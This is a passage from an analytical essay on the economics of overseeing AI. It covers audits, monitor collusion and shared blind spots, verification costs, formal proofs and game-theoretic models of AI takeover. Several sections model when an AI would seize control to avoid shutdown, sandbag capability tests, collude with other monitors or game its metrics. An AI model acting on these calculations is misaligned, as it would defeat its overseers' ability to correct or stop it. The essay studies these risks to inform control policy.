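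Townsend then shows that random audits can do better. Suppose a project returns 100 in a good year and 20 in a bad one, with equal probability, and the borrower owes 40 in a good year and all 20 in a bad one. A borrower who falsely reports a bad year keeps 80 instead of 60. If a dishonest borrower who is audited loses everything, and the borrower cares only about the average outcome, auditing a quarter of the reports of a bad year is enough to make lying unprofitable. The investor then audits one project in eight instead of one in two. If the penalty for lying had no limit, the audit rate could fall almost to zero, as in Becker's argument.

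The general rule is to check the reports that would benefit a liar. For borrowers, those are claims of failure, so a lender has a smaller share of reports to check when projects do well. For AI systems, they are usually claims of success, such as a report that new software passes all its tests. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' examples, the auditor checks only the questions the solver tries to answer, not those it declines. The share of AI systems' reports that need checking could therefore rise as the systems become able to attempt more tasks.

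### Agents that monitor other agents

Checking is expensive for outsiders, so having agents check one another may cost less. Varian's *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (1989) examines the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh, which lent small sums to villagers in groups of about five. If one member fell behind on payments, the others could lose access to credit, so they had reason to choose reliable partners and monitor them. The bank recovered 98 percent of its loans, compared with 30 to 40 percent for conventional lenders in the country, though other differences between the lenders may explain some of the gap.

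In Varian's model, a bank interviews one randomly chosen member of a group of borrowers and lends to the whole group if that person is a good risk. If an interview costs $10 and a good loan earns $3, interviewing a single borrower loses money, but one interview that covers five borrowers is worthwhile. This works as long as good borrowers refuse to form groups with bad ones.

A bad borrower can undo the scheme by bribing the other members, offering to share the loan with them in return for being let in. Varian finds that good borrowers will refuse only if their own projects return more than twice the investment. Lending to members one at a time, and stopping if someone fails to repay, makes a bad partner more costly to the rest. For a group of four considering a fifth member, the required return then falls from 2 to about 1.33 times the investment.

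Kolt warns that AI monitors are open to the same failures as the agents they watch, and Agarwal and colleagues note that a solver and an auditor may collude. Two copies of the same model might collude without a bribe if they shared an aim that their operator did not. Che, Huang and Zhang (2021), in *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy*, model a human supervisor who can misjudge workers' effort and take bribes from them. They find that allowing some collusion can nonetheless help the employer, because it can correct mistaken reports that would have punished people who worked hard. An AI operator would find it hard to allow only the collusion that corrects mistakes.

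Monitors can also fail together without colluding. If two monitors each miss half of all misconduct and their mistakes are independent, both miss 25 percent of cases. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.8, both miss 45 percent, so the second monitor adds very little. Monitors built from the same model or trained on the same data are likely to share blind spots. *Monitoring in Multiagent Organizations* (Baldenius, Melumad and Ziv) finds that when one monitor's signals about different workers are positively correlated, a firm should spread its workers across several monitors, because this makes comparisons between workers more useful. For AI, that would be a reason to pay for several different monitoring models instead of relying on the cheapest one.

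If the monitors also need monitoring, the cost depends on how expensive each layer is compared with the one below. Suppose each layer costs a fraction *c* of the layer it watches. The total cost of all the layers, as a fraction of the cost of the original work, is

c + c² + c³ + … = c / (1 − c)

When *c* is 10 percent, the total is about 11 percent, so monitoring the monitors adds only about 1 percentage point. When *c* is 50 percent, the total is 100 percent, and control costs as much as the work itself. If every monitor costs as much as the system it watches, the total grows without limit as layers are added, so the operator has to stop at some layer and rely on people, sampling or trust.

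## When checking costs more than doing the work

Layers of monitoring stay cheap as long as each one costs much less than the work it covers. This is hard to achieve when the last layer is a person, because people's time doesn't get cheaper when computers do. If AI keeps making a task cheaper to do but a person still has to check the result, checking could become most of the task's cost. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu model the economy around this problem and argue that it will lead firms to use a great deal of AI work that nobody has checked.

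### A fixed cost of checking

Suppose a task costs $90 to do and $10 to check, so checking is 10 percent of the total. If the cost of doing it falls a hundredfold, to $0.90, and a check still costs $10, checking becomes about 92 percent of the total. The total falls from $100 to $10.90, but it can't fall below $10 unless checking also gets cheaper, however cheap AI becomes.

The effect on GDP depends on how much more of the task people buy at the lower price. Suppose the task starts at 1 percent of GDP, so checking it takes 0.1 percent, and the price then falls by a factor of 9.2. In the table, a demand elasticity of 1 means that people buy about 1 percent more for each 1 percent fall in price, and GDP in dollars stays the same.

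| Demand elasticity | Amount bought afterward | Checking as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same as before | 0.10% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 times as much | 0.30% |
| 1 | 9.2 times as much | 0.92% |
| 1.5 | 28 times as much | 2.8% |

People need only one tax return a year, so cheaper returns would barely change the share of GDP spent on control, even if checking made up 92 percent of a return's cost. If software became cheaper, people might buy far more of it, and checking would then take a larger share of GDP.

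In the extreme case, every task in the economy is like this one. The people and machines that AI frees from doing the work can then move only into checking, which takes about 92 percent of all resources. Output is 9.2 times as large, because each task needs only 10.9 percent of the resources it needed before. People would therefore be much richer than before, despite spending nearly everything on checks. Since the share and output rise by the same factor, control spending has an output elasticity of 2 during the change. The elasticity would later fall toward 1, because the share could barely rise any further.

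### Which tasks people can afford to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu line up all tasks from the easiest to automate, at position 0, to the hardest, at position 1. Each task has two costs:

cost to automate = position / computing power

cost to check = wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long a mistake takes to show. A typo that stops a program from running shows up in milliseconds, while a bad investment in a new company takes years. A long wait raises the cost of checking because the checker remains responsible for the result until the outcome is known. Experience lowers that cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

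A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than a worker's wage. It can afford to check the result if the check costs less than its verification budget, the most it would pay to know that the work is right. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

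The verifiable share is the fraction of tasks in the safe industrial zone. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check.

Suppose agents can cheaply do 40 percent of tasks, and people can afford to check any task whose outcome shows within 5 years. If feedback times are spread evenly from 0 to 10 years, for easy and hard tasks alike, people can check half of all tasks. The verifiable share is then 20 percent. Another 20 percent of tasks are in the runaway risk zone, because agents can cheaply do them but people can't afford to check them. If computing power doubles, both shares rise to 40 percent.

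The measurability gap in this example starts at minus 10 percentage points, even though a fifth of tasks are already in the runaway risk zone. The gap is negative because it also counts tasks that people can check but agents can't do. Catalini, Hui and Wu acknowledge this. The size of the runaway risk zone is a better guide to the danger.

Their cost of checking also includes more than control spending. An expert who stands behind an investment for eight years may spend only a few days examining it, and most of the fee pays for bearing the risk. That part of the fee, like an insurance premium, transfers money but uses little labor. Some tasks that are too expensive to check in the model would therefore take few resources to check.

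### Why experts may become scarce

People learn to judge work partly by doing it. Catalini, Hui and Wu worry that automating junior jobs will leave too few people with the experience to check what agents produce, a problem they call the missing junior loop. In their model, experience eventually settles at

experience = (time on real work + time on simulated practice) / rate at which skills fade

In the example above, doubling computing power cuts the share of tasks people do themselves from 60 to 20 percent. If their time on real work falls in proportion and they don't practice in other ways, their experience falls to a third of its earlier level and checks cost three times as much. People can then afford to check only tasks whose outcome becomes clear within 20 months, which is a sixth of all tasks. The verifiable share falls from 20 to 13 percent even though agents can do twice as many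 tasks, and two thirds of all tasks end up in the runaway risk zone.

Simulated practice could prevent this, much as flight simulators train pilots. To keep experience at its original level in the example, people would need to spend two thirds as much time on simulations as they once spent on all their real work. If they trained only to supervise AI, that time would count as control spending. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect AI to make such training much better, but they see a limit, because agents could already do any task that a computer can simulate perfectly.

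Experts may also help replace themselves. When a lawyer corrects a contract drafted by an AI system or a programmer rejects its code, their feedback can become training data. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the codifier's curse. It harms the experts' careers, but it could reduce control spending if later systems made fewer mistakes or learned to do the checking.

The prediction that losing experience makes checks more expensive depends on wages. The core model keeps the wage fixed. Elsewhere, Catalini, Hui and Wu consider the case where pay rises faster than experience, so that an expert with twice the experience earns more than twice as much. Their formula then implies that less experienced checkers cost less per check, so losing experience would make checking cheaper.

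### Why firms may use unchecked work

Suppose using an agent saves a firm $100 per task compared with hiring a person, and unchecked work causes $200 of harm per task on average. The firm pays for only a fifth of that harm, and its customers and the public bear the rest. A check that prevents the harm costs $50. The firm gains $60 without the check and $50 with it, so it skips the check, and society as a whole loses $100 per task.

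If the firm had to pay for all the harm, it would buy the check, but if the check cost $150 instead, it would give the task back to a person. Stricter liability can therefore raise control spending on some tasks and stop the automation of others. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect firms to hire expert checkers mainly where failure is expensive for the firm itself, as in health care, finance and defense.

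Firms also have a reason to wait for others to develop better ways to check AI work, because they can often copy the results. Each firm bears the full cost of its own effort but gets only part of the benefit, so together they spend too little.

### How much human time control might take

The model also describes how much oversight it takes to keep AI systems doing what people want. Alignment in the model is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the systems' behavior matches what people intended. It wears away as the measurability gap widens, and human oversight restores it. Let *T* be the share of human time that goes to steering and checking AI, *G* the measurability gap and η the sensitivity of alignment to the gap. When *G* is positive, alignment settles at

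alignment = T / (T + η × G)

Keeping alignment at 90 percent therefore requires

T = 9 × η × G

If η were 0.05, keeping alignment at 90 percent would take 13.5 percent of human time with a gap of 0.3, and 45 percent with the widest possible gap, 1. Keeping it at 99 percent would take eleven times as much oversight, which is more than people have time for in either case.

Nobody has measured η, so these percentages are not forecasts. But the formula does imply a ceiling on the share of human time that oversight requires. The gap can't exceed 1, so once agents can do every task cheaply, more computing power doesn't increase that share, as long as people's ability to check stays the same. The model puts no such ceiling on the harm, which grows with the amount of unchecked work.

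### Cheaper checkers

These results assume that checking depends on human time. Catalini, Hui and Wu partly build this assumption into their definitions. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a programmer writes an automatic test, they reclassify it as ordinary execution, so only work that people must do remains under verification. This is reasonable for studying what limits growth, but a firm that buys an automatic test because it distrusts its agents is still spending on control.

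AI checks are getting cheaper quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. On a test of doctoral-level science, for example, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $0.30 per question to reach a score of 75 percent in January 2025, and a newer model did about as well for $0.0004 in mid-2026 (Tabarrok, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*). The price of computing has fallen only a sixth as fast, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026).

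At that pace, an AI check that costs $10 today would cost $0.77 in a year and $0.06 in two years, if today's model were still good enough to do it. If the checker had to match the newest systems, the cost of checking would fall more slowly, but so would the cost of the work being checked.

Even a little human checking can make up most of the total cost. Suppose $8 of the $10 check in the first example pays for an AI monitor and $2 pays for a person. After a hundredfold fall in AI costs, the work costs $0.90, the monitor $0.08 and the person $2. Checking is then 70 percent of the total instead of 92 percent, and nearly all of that is the person's time. If the AI monitor did the whole check, checking would stay at 10 percent of the total.

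Catalini, Hui and Wu assume that alignment drifts much faster when AI does the checking, because AI monitors may share blind spots with the systems they check. They do not measure this effect, but the risk of shared blind spots makes checkers that aren't AI models especially valuable.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker is a small, conventional program that tests whether each step of a mathematical argument follows from earlier ones. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI system writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the system has to try again. Readers can therefore trust a proof that passes without having to trust its author.

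Programmers can use the same method to show that software lacks certain faults, but this used to take a great deal of labor. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about twenty person-years (Lim, Tu and colleagues, *Pre-QED*, 2026), though seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of code (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026).

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem showed how much AI can reduce that effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

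The project began with 239 test programs that the libraries' developers already had. Each one feeds random data to a library to see whether the library crashes. Software turned each test program into a mathematical statement that the program would finish normally for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, and Claude wrote a proof of the statement for a checker called Rocq. When Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library and proved the statement for the repaired version. Lim and colleagues report that the project uncovered hundreds of bugs. A typical proof ran to about 600,000 lines, and people needed to review almost none of those lines.

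The developers still distrusted Claude somewhat, because it could have made a program crash-proof by removing the program's intended functions. They therefore penalized changes to the libraries during the task, and logged and audited every change. These measures count as control spending, but they cover the changes rather than the much longer proofs.

Proof checkers can also save mathematicians months of reading. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Claude has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checking programs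 accepted the proof before any person had read it.

Many AI results still lack a machine-checked proof, even in mathematics. OpenAI posted 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and Novaknown mentions 290 machine-checked files. If each file belonged to a different paper, they would cover about 40 percent of the total. Readers would have had to verify the rest some other way, such as by checking the arguments themselves. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error.

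### What proofs leave for people to check

A proof checker can't verify that a proof is of the intended theorem. According to Novaknown, about 38 of OpenAI's 290 files (13 percent) did not state the theorem the paper claimed.

The same problem affects software. Lim and colleagues describe a library that lets a program read a file in pieces. The developers' test program reads only once, and a proof can show that this program never crashes. But if another program asks for 40 bytes of a 64-byte file and then for 40 more, the library reads 16 bytes past the end of the file. So the library is unsafe even though the proof is correct. Lim and colleagues have built test programs that cover every permitted way of using 29 libraries. Proofs about these programs would give stronger guarantees but are harder to write.

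AI systems can help write the statements too, but they make mistakes that are easy to miss. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which a system had to translate a deliberately false claim about a number *x* for which 3^*x* = 5. The system added the condition that *x* is a whole number. No whole number satisfies the equation, so the claim became true only because it applied to nothing. They also cite a study in which an AI agent wrote valid formal statements for 89.5 percent of graduate-level problems but captured the intended meaning in only 60.5 percent. Tolmach and Klaus write for a company that sells software verification, but the studies they cite support their main point.

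Proof checking reduces human work but doesn't remove it, and researchers who use AI to write proofs still do some checking by hand. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), a project on processor design, agents wrote most of the proofs, and in one case people reviewed about 500 lines of definitions. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) ran 1,595 agent sessions on part of a file-compression library but made the final decisions about what the proofs had to establish.

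That smaller task can still require an expert. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes having Claude formalize a recent theorem in financial mathematics while he was on vacation. After three weeks, he had a finished proof of more than 100,000 lines. But he knew little about the field and said he couldn't discuss the mathematics, so a specialist would be better placed to judge whether the formal theorem matched the original.

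Much work can't be checked by proof, because nobody can write a theorem that says a business strategy is wise or that a lesson will help a child years later. Catalini, Hui and Wu give the example of an AI tutor that keeps students satisfied by handing them answers. The tutor scores well on every immediate measure while the students learn less. A drug's harm may likewise appear only after many people have taken it, as happened with thalidomide.

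Even in computing, people remain a bottleneck where proof isn't available. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model flagged 6,202 possible flaws in open-source software that it rated serious. By an early update from Anthropic, outside security firms and the company's own staff had carefully assessed 1,752 of them, or 28 percent. Of those, 91 percent were real and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. Repairs take longer still. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 AI-found flaws to the people who maintain the software and knew of repairs to only 629 (Anthropic, 2026).

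Proof is most useful for AI control when the limit on the AI system is a property of software. For example, an operator might prove that a program confining the system never lets it open a network connection. Proving that the system won't misuse the access it does have is much harder, because that would require a precise definition of misuse.

### Whether supervision can keep pace

Where proof isn't possible, operators could have AI systems do much of the supervising. More capable systems would make supervision harder, but they would also help improve it, though only if they cooperated. EleutherAI, an AI research group, models this as a race between two pools of AI labor. Cooperative work helps make the next generation of AI systems easier to oversee and correct, while uncooperative work makes that generation harder to oversee and more likely to be uncooperative too.

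EleutherAI uses the term "leakage" for cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative systems. Detection and repair make uncooperative labor cooperative again. As a simplified example, suppose 1 percent of cooperative work turns uncooperative each month, and operators find and fix 3 percent of uncooperative work. The two flows balance when a quarter of all work is uncooperative, because 1 percent of 75 equals 3 percent of 25. To bring the uncooperative share down to 10 percent, operators would have to fix 9 percent a month, three times the original rate. To bring it down to 1 percent, they would have to fix 99 percent a month, 33 times the original rate.

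EleutherAI's full model is more complicated, partly because uncooperative systems undermine supervision, but with its central estimates the uncooperative share also settles at about 25 percent. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 percent as high risk, though it calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary. The share would fall just below 10 percent if leakage were half as large, if uncooperative systems were about 30 percent worse at reproducing their behavior, or if detection and repair were three to six times as effective.

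EleutherAI concludes that developers now invest too little in safety, but the model doesn't estimate how much would be enough. If effectiveness rose in proportion to spending, developers would have to spend three to six times as much on detection and repair. A lab that put 5 percent of its computing power into such work, the share that Gan's model lab gives to safety research, would then need 15 to 30 percent. The increase would be larger if extra spending had diminishing returns, and smaller if cheaper AI lowered the cost of the extra work.

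Operators might also have to increase spending quickly. In the median run that ends badly, the uncooperative share passes 20 percent when AI systems contribute ten times as much as people to building new AI. A simple extrapolation puts that about 1.4 years after the two contributions are equal. In the fastest bad runs, it takes about five months. EleutherAI finds no single moment when people lose control, which suggests that operators would have to keep adjusting their spending.

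These results depend heavily on uncertain inputs. EleutherAI assumes that all misbehavior spreads to later systems, though it says this is not true today. If only some misbehavior spreads, the uncooperative share stays small. The model also keeps the leakage rate constant, but the rate could fall if developers learn to prevent accidents, or rise if more complex systems make accidents more common.

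If supervisors miss part of what an AI system does wrong, newer tests should find more misbehavior than older tests did in the same model. EleutherAI finds this pattern in the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. The pattern suggests that earlier tests missed some misbehavior, but it doesn't show whether supervisors are falling further behind. EleutherAI proposes testing old models repeatedly with new methods to estimate what fraction of misbehavior each generation of tests missed. If that fraction grew as AI systems became more capable, keeping the same level of control would require either better methods or more spending.

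## Models in which an AI system can take instead of trade

Models of policing and supervision assume that someone stays strong enough to punish or correct the agents. A few papers drop this assumption and model what an AI system would do if it could take what people own. None of them estimates what control would cost, but together they suggest that spending on control works only until AI systems become much more capable than the people controlling them. After that, a society might spend little on control because it had already lost control.

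### When punishment is worth its cost

In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson imagines a very capable AI system that needs zinc to make paper clips and gives no weight to human welfare. People own the zinc, which the system can buy or steal. After a theft, people can do nothing, or they can spend resources to take the zinc back and punish the system, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The payoffs below use made-up numbers that follow Thompson's ranking.

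| Outcome | Payoff to the AI system | Payoff to people |
|---|---|---|
| The system buys the zinc | 40 | 20 |
| It steals, and people do nothing | 100 | −100 |
| It steals, and people punish it | −50 | −30 |

Once a theft has happened, people would rather pay 30 for punishment than lose 100. The system foresees this and buys the zinc. If punishment cost 120, people would leave the theft unpunished, and the system would steal. The threat deters theft only if punishment costs less than the harm from the theft.

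When the threat works, there are no thefts to punish, so nobody pays the 30. The game leaves out the actual control spending, which is the cost of staying able to detect and punish thefts.

The game also suggests that small thefts are hard to stop. If punishing a theft costs people 30 whatever its size, they will ignore a theft of 29, and ten of those would cost them 290. A government that always punished theft, even at a loss, could deter these small thefts.

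### Whether the system would fight for control

An AI system that expects people to shut it down has a reason to resist. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a system that earns a reward of 1 in every period it runs. In each period, people shut it down with probability *p*. The system can instead pay a one-time cost to seize control, after which it runs forever. It values a reward in the next period at δ times the same reward now, so a δ close to 1 means that it is patient. It seizes control if the cost is below

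C* = δ / (1 − δ) − 1 / (1 − δ(1 − p))

The first term is the value of running forever from the next period on, and the second is the value of running until people shut the system down.

| Patience (δ) | Chance of shutdown per period | Highest cost the system would pay to seize control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.7 periods of reward |
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 90 |
| 0.999 | 1% | 908 |

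Spending that only makes shutdown more likely could therefore backfire. With δ at 0.99, raising the chance of shutdown from 1 to 10 percent nearly doubles how much the system would give up to escape it. Operators would also have to make a takeover more costly or less likely to succeed.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If an attempt could fail, and the only penalty were shutdown after a failure, then with δ at 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown, the system would try only if its chance of success were above 51 percent. With a 10 percent chance of shutdown, it would try if its chance of success were above 9 percent. Containment would then have to stop more than nine attempts in ten, instead of about half.

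In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the same problem arises under current law. AI companies own their systems and have good reason to shut down or retrain any whose goals differ from theirs. A system that expects this has little more to lose, so further penalties barely deter it. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, so that peaceful trade becomes worth more to them than conflict. Like higher wages for workers, this might reduce the need for supervision, but it would also give AI systems resources. They would make the rights conditional on the systems not using those resources to become more dangerous, and someone would have to pay to check that.

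### How a system could become strong enough

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) describes an economy in which any agent can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI system starts with no resources and no strength, and it can spend resources to become stronger. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the system keeps getting stronger until it owns everything.

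The first theft matters most, because a system that starts with nothing has nothing to spend on it. Suppose each group of people holds 10 units of wealth, and the system must spend 6 to become strong enough to rob the next group. The system can't begin if the first theft requires any spending, but if it can rob the weakest group without spending anything, perhaps by tricking the most gullible people, it can fund every later theft. Protecting the easiest targets might therefore achieve a lot for little money, although a system that could earn money honestly could use it to fund the first theft.

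Gans then gives a reason why the system might not try to gain power. He assumes that an AI system can improve itself only by creating specialized AI systems, and that gaining power requires one designed for that purpose. The new system would be stronger than its creator and have a different goal, so it could take the creator's resources too. A system whose goal is to make paper clips would foresee this and never create it. It would still create systems to do research, because they would not be strong enough to take its resources.

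If Gans is right, people could spend very little on preventing takeovers, because AI systems would avoid the risk for their own reasons. He acknowledges that the argument fails if a system can improve itself directly while keeping its original goal. The systems' caution also wouldn't stop people from building power-seeking systems, as an army might.

### When sanctions no longer work

Thompson next supposes that the AI system is too strong to punish. Sanctioning it would use up people's resources and achieve nothing, so rational people would not try. They may still have other protection.

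One possibility is competition. Suppose several equally strong systems each dominate their own area. If one of them steals everything, some people move their production to a rival's area. The system can avoid this by skimming, which means taking little enough that people stay. Let *S* be what it gets by stealing everything once, *s* what it gets in each later period after people have moved, and *T* what it gets in each period by skimming. It skims if

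δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

If *S* is 100, *s* is 20 and *T* is 60, the system skims as long as δ is at least 0.5.

The same condition applies if a single system dominates everywhere and nobody can leave. Stealing everything still reduces what the system can take later, because people produce little if they expect to lose it. A patient system therefore takes only part of what they make, like a ruler who collects taxes. Thompson expects such a system to be patient because software has no natural lifespan.

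In the last case, the system gets only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. If the system wants more, it has to pay in advance for goods that don't exist yet. Suppose buying the goods is worth 50 to it and ignoring people is worth 30. It will pay in advance if it values goods delivered later at least 60 percent as much as goods delivered immediately. Otherwise it ignores people, and they remain at subsistence.

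Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people can't punish the system, they can't leave, and the system gives little weight to the future.

Most of what people lose in these cases would not count as control spending. A population that gave up 60 percent of its output to an AI system every year could have a control share of zero. People who produced only enough to live on would forgo most of their potential output without spending anything on control.

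In Saklakov's model, a more patient AI system is more willing to seize control because it has more future reward to protect. In Thompson's, patience makes a system that is already in control take less. Making AI systems less patient might therefore make a takeover less likely, but worse if it happened.

### How long people keep their leverage

Thompson's patient ruler holds back only because people make something it wants. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) considers what happens as that reason disappears. In this model, people and AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources. People have leverage because AI may need what they supply and because they may be able to damage it if bargaining fails.

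Let θ be the fraction of its output that AI could produce without human help. Let γ be the damage people could do, as a fraction of what AI could produce with all the resources, and let *x* be the share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI system that doesn't care about people will leave them that well off only if

x < 1 − θ + γ

Suppose AI makes resources in human hands three times as productive, so people need a third of them. If AI needs no human help, θ is 1, and people must be able to threaten more than a third of its potential output.

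That threat could become unaffordable. Suppose people have an income of 100, and each unit they spend lets them threaten 10 units of damage. If AI could produce 100, they would need to threaten about 33 units of damage, which would cost 3.3 percent of their income. If AI could produce 1,000, the threat would cost 33 percent of their income, and at 10,000 it would cost more than three times their income. The cost would rise more slowly if AI also made people's own resources more productive, because they would then need to spend a smaller share of those resources. Mohseni assumes, but does not show, that people's ability to do damage won't keep up with AI's output.

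People's leverage can also fail earlier, while AI still needs them, because a strong bargainer may pay them only enough to keep them working. In Mohseni's main illustration, people fall below their earlier standard of living when AI can produce about a third of its output alone, although a deal that kept them above it would be possible until that share reached two thirds.

People also have leverage only if they control something AI can't get elsewhere. In Mohseni's example, 5 percent of the population controls the computing supply. This group stays better off than before AI until AI can produce about 92 percent of its output alone, even if AI cares nothing for people. Everyone else depends on AI's goodwill much earlier. Spending to secure the chip supply could therefore protect the supply's owners far more than other people.

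Sanctions matter even if most AI systems care about people. Suppose systems multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, and aligned systems leave 10 percent of theirs to people. Misaligned systems keep everything, so they multiply faster unless monitors penalize them. If monitors take half the resources of each misaligned system they catch, they must catch more than 20 percent of misaligned systems for aligned ones to multiply faster. If aligned systems left 60 percent to people, catching every misaligned system would not be enough, because each would lose only 50 percent.

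This form of control works by slowing the spread of misaligned AI systems, so it doesn't require them to fear punishment. It can fail if AI systems do the monitoring. In the 10 percent example, suppose monitors catch half of misaligned systems when those are rare, and a smaller share as misaligned systems replace aligned monitors. Misaligned systems then take over once they exceed 60 percent of the population.

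### Why a low control share is ambiguous

Salib and Goldstein set aside both AI systems that people can always control and those that are "too strong to do much about". In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein explains that the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power widens. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each side would expect to get 40 percent by fighting, so both would prefer an equal split. If AI were 99.9 percent likely to win and the war would destroy only 0.1 percent of resources, AI would expect to get about 99.8 percent by fighting. People could then bargain for at most 0.2 percent.

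The table shows how such a widening gap could affect the control share if people pay for effective sanctions whenever these cost less than the losses they prevent. All figures are made-up percentages of output.

| Gap in capability | Cost of effective sanctions | Losses without them | Control share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Moderate | 4% | 20% | 4% |
| Large | 16% | 40% | 16% |
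| Very large | 64% | 60% | 0% |

The share of output spent on control rises until control fails, then drops to zero. Someone who saw only the final share might think AI had become safe. Actual governments might keep paying for sanctions that no longer worked, so a high share wouldn't prove people were in control either.

A low share could also mean that AI systems are well aligned, that a cheap threat deters them, that firms are neglecting control, or that people have shut down the most dangerous systems. In Saklakov's model, people shut down a system whenever they know it would lose nothing by fighting. The cost of a shutdown is the output the system would have produced.

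Other evidence, such as losses from theft and misuse or whether operators can still shut systems down, could help distinguish these cases. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of what AI needs, including labor, chips and power, still depends on people.

Capability tests may not show whether a system could take instead of trade. If people would stop any system that looked too capable, a capable system has a reason to do badly on the tests on purpose. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 100 to it, and it loses 5 by hiding its ability, whether or not it is caught. It will hide its ability unless the tests catch at least 95 percent of such attempts. Mohseni finds that aligned systems may hide their abilities too, so catching a system doing this doesn't show that it is misaligned.

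### Objections and the effect of alignment

Most of the models treat AI as a single party, although Thompson considers competing systems and Mohseni considers a population of variants. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that advanced AI systems may have trouble cooperating with one another. If so, operators could use some systems to watch others, and control would look more like policing than defense. Salib and Goldstein reply that copies with the same goals may effectively act as one party. Goldstein adds that even poorly coordinated systems could fight something like a guerrilla war.

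Another objection is that the models mostly treat what AI systems want, and what they can expect from people, as fixed. Developers can retrain systems and change how they treat them. In Saklakov's model, the chance of shutdown is the same however a system behaves. If good behavior reduced it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per period, a system with a δ of 0.99 would give up at most 8 periods of reward to seize control, instead of 48.75. A credible promise to keep well-behaved systems running could therefore replace some spending on containment.

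The models also leave out work on making AI systems better aligned, though most can be used to show what that work would achieve. Suppose the system in the zinc example gave people's gains and losses half the weight of its own. Theft would then be worth 100 − 50 = 50 to it and trade 40 + 10 = 50, so it would be indifferent between them. At any higher weight, it would trade even without a threat of punishment.

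Saklakov represents alignment as a very large penalty for seizing control. Partial alignment would also help, by reducing the amount of containment needed. If a system would give up as much as 48.75 periods of reward to take over, and containment imposed a penalty of 10, an aversion to taking over worth another 39 would be enough to deter it.

In Mohseni's model, an AI system that no longer needs people must care about them more as it becomes more capable. If people need a third of the resources, the system must put at least 84 percent of its weight on human welfare when its capability is 10, and 98 percent when it is 100. These percentages depend on the model's units, and the rise toward 100 percent depends on the system always wanting more resources. If its goals could be satisfied, a much lower weight would be enough.

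Better alignment methods could backfire in Gans's model. They would solve the original problem if people used them to give their own systems the right goals. But a misaligned system that learned the same methods could make the systems it creates loyal to itself, so it would no longer have a reason to avoid creating powerful ones.

For alignment to save money, people also have to be able to tell that the system is aligned. Saklakov points out that people may shut down a harmless system on suspicion alone. Even the operators of a perfectly aligned system would therefore have to pay for enough checking to know they could trust it.

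## What overseeing and securing AI costs today

AI companies already pay for some of this checking, and a few have published what it costs. Anthropic screens its chatbot's traffic for dangerous requests at about 1 percent of the computing cost of answering that traffic. OpenAI estimates that watching its most capable agents adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of running them. Both figures are shares of computing, which is still a small part of the economy. Even with allowances for staff, human review and computer security, control spending in the United States is probably between 0.02 and 0.5 percent of GDP. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how people spend their time.

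### How screening became cheap

Anthropic's safety classifiers are AI models that defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. One classifier checks the user's message against a written set of rules, and another checks the main model's reply. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips, collects the published results. In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. It also raised computing costs by 23.7 percent, according to Anthropic.

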